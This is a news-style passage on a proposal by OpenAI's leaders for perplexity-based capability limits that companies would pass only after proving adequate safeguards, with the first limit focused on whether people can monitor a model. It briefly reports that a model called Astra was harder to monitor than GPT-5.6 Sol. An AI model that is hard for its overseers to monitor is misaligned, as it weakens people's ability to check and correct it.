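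Writing those standards requires a measure of capability that everyone can check. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because those scores come from the company's internal code.

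For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor a model. In its own tests, Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
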